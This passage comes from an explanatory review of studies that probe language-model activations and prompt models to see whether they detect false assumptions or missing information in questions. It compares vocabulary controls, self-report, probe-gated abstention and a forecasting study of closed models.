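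Wagner repeated the test on CREPE, a set of questions posted on Reddit, about a quarter of which rest on a false assumption. The questions with and without false assumptions come from the same forum, and the word-based classifier's AUROC fell to 0.59. The AUROC from activations also fell, to between 0.69 and 0.78 depending on the model and method. The activations still carry some signal beyond vocabulary, but it is much weaker than the SelfAware figures suggest.

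Neither dataset tests for information missing from a supplied text. The best control for that is a set of matched pairs. SUM already contained such pairs, and Kamiński and colleagues built their own from MuSiQue by replacing one needed paragraph with a similar one that lacked the fact. A classifier based on words scored 0.24 on SUM and 0.48 on MuSiQue, while the probes scored at least 44 points higher. A score of 0.24 is worse than guessing, probably because the training data often included a nearly identical problem with the opposite label.

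Wording therefore can't explain the results on these two sets, though a probe could still be detecting something other than the missing information. A deleted condition can make a contest problem read oddly, and a substituted paragraph may fit poorly with the others. A good further test would use Ouyang's food-price problems to compare problems missing a sentence needed for the answer with problems of the same length missing an irrelevant one, since both read equally naturally.

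### Asking the model directly

Wagner found that asking models directly about a question worked less well than using their activations on both SelfAware and CREPE. For SelfAware, Wagner asked the models whether they could answer each question correctly and scored them by their confidence in saying yes. The AUROC was 0.88 for a 2B Gemma model and 0.81 for Llama 3.1 8B, but only 0.61 to 0.66 for the Qwen models. For CREPE, Wagner asked whether the question's assumptions were sound. Four of the models scored between 0.64 and 0.67, and the fifth scored 0.43 because it said yes for nearly every question.

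In a second experiment, Wagner tested how Llama 3.1 8B replied to 120 CREPE questions with a false assumption and 120 without one. By default, the model challenged none of them. When told to point out false assumptions, it challenged 74% of the questions that had one, but also 57% of those that didn't. In one reply, it wrongly claimed that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, is not an antibiotic.

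| When the model gets the instruction | False assumptions challenged | Sound questions challenged |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 0% |
| Always | 74% | 57% |
| On a random 35% of questions | 26% | 20% |
| On the 35% that a probe finds most suspect | 42% | 14% |

The random condition provides a control that Liu and colleagues' experiment lacked. The probe led to more justified challenges and fewer unjustified ones than the same number of random warnings, so its choice of questions mattered. Results were similar for Qwen2.5-7B, which challenged 78% of the sound questions and 76% of the false ones when the instruction was always present.

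These results don't fully fit either hypothesis. The activations differ between sound and unsound questions, so in that sense the model detects the problem. But when instructed to object to unsound questions, it objects to sound and unsound ones almost indiscriminately. An instruction can make the model object more readily without helping it use the information that the probe uses. False assumptions may be a hard case, since one added instruction produced few false abstentions on small reading and mathematics tests.

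### One signal or several

For a probe to be useful outside the test it was trained on, different kinds of missing information would have to leave a similar trace. Kamiński and colleagues trained probes on one dataset and tested them on another in six recent open-weight models, the largest with 31 billion parameters. Within a single dataset, the AUROC averaged between 0.94 and 0.98. Between datasets, it depended on what was missing:

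| Training and test questions | Range of AUROC |
|---|---|
| SUM and UMWP, in both directions | 0.77 to 0.97 |
| SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue, in both directions | 0.77 to 0.90 |
| Mathematics and SQuAD 2.0, in both directions | 0.38 to 0.94 |
| Mathematics and MuSiQue, in both directions | 0.17 to 0.90 |
| Trained on SelfAware, tested on SUM | 0.46 to 0.57 |

Probes trained on one dataset worked well on another when both lacked the same kind of information, either a quantity in a problem or a fact in a passage. Between mathematics and passages, they worked well in some cases but ranked most questions in the wrong order in others. The results also depended on the layer. At the layers that worked best for a smaller group of datasets, probes transferred between mathematics and passages with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.94.

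Models may have separate signals for missing facts and for questions that nobody can answer, but Kamiński and colleagues consider the question unresolved. To test it, they removed from the activations everything they could predict from the questions' vocabulary. In three of the six models, the SelfAware probes then worked better on SUM than before, with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.80.

They also tried using a probe to decide when a model should abstain. In four models, they trained the probe on the other datasets and replaced the model's reply with a fixed abstention whenever the probe's estimate passed 50%. This raised the share of correct replies by 15 to 21 percentage points over the unmodified model, but a one-line instruction to abstain did 5 to 9 points better than the probe. In the two models they examined most closely, the probe flagged 94% to 99% of the mathematics problems and none of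 the SQuAD questions. It usually ranked the questions within each dataset better than chance, but a threshold that worked for one dataset did not work for another.

All these results concern what a probe can decode. Kamiński and colleagues ran no steering experiment and do not claim that the signal affects what the models write.

### Models that outsiders can't look inside

Outside researchers can study closed models such as Claude or Gemini only through their replies. Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, tested twelve models, many of them closed, on questions such as whether a share price will be higher in ten trading days. A model could answer with a probability, search the web or decline on the grounds that the outcome is unpredictable.

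The models gave an answer in 6.5% of cases when they had only the question, and in 54.0% when they also had a panel of market indicators. In a separate comparison on 24 events, models answered more often when they had more relevant-looking data, whether the data was real or invented. They answered in 24.5% of cases with a short panel, 37.6% with a full panel of real data, and 36.8% with a full panel of invented numbers.

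The models differed widely, and three Claude models produced most of the average effect in that comparison, going from 1.4% with the short panel to 40.3% with either full one. Three models nearly always gave an answer and four never did, though most replies from one of those four were unreadable. The models could read the panels, and were almost always right on questions that could be answered from them, such as whether an indicator was above a certain value.

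Aggarwal then asked the models to judge whether the outcome was knowable before they chose what to do. With the full panel, they classified it as unpredictable 90% of the time, and after doing so they almost never gave an answer. Aggarwal concludes that the models have this judgment but don't use it when they act. The experiment doesn't quite establish this, because a model that has just written that an outcome is unpredictable has an obvious reason not to answer, and it may not have made that judgment without being asked.

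The questions also differ from those on which models lost accuracy. As Aggarwal points out, no extra sentence would settle a future share price. A forecast can be a reasonable reply to an uncertain question. With the full panel, the stated probabilities were on average less than 8 points from 50%, and a reply of "55%" is much less misleading than a book price of $26. The study shows that relevant-looking data can make some models more likely to answer, but it doesn't measure how they handle information missing from a text.

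A closer test would use matched word problems. A researcher could give a closed model the Kyle problem with and without its discount, adding irrelevant figures such as the shop's rent to some copies. The researcher would ask for the original price in one conversation and whether the text determines that price in another. If the model usually judged both versions correctly but still gave false answers when asked for the price, an inability to tell whether the text determines the price couldn't explain those answers. The researcher still wouldn't know whether the model had detected the missing information while calculating.
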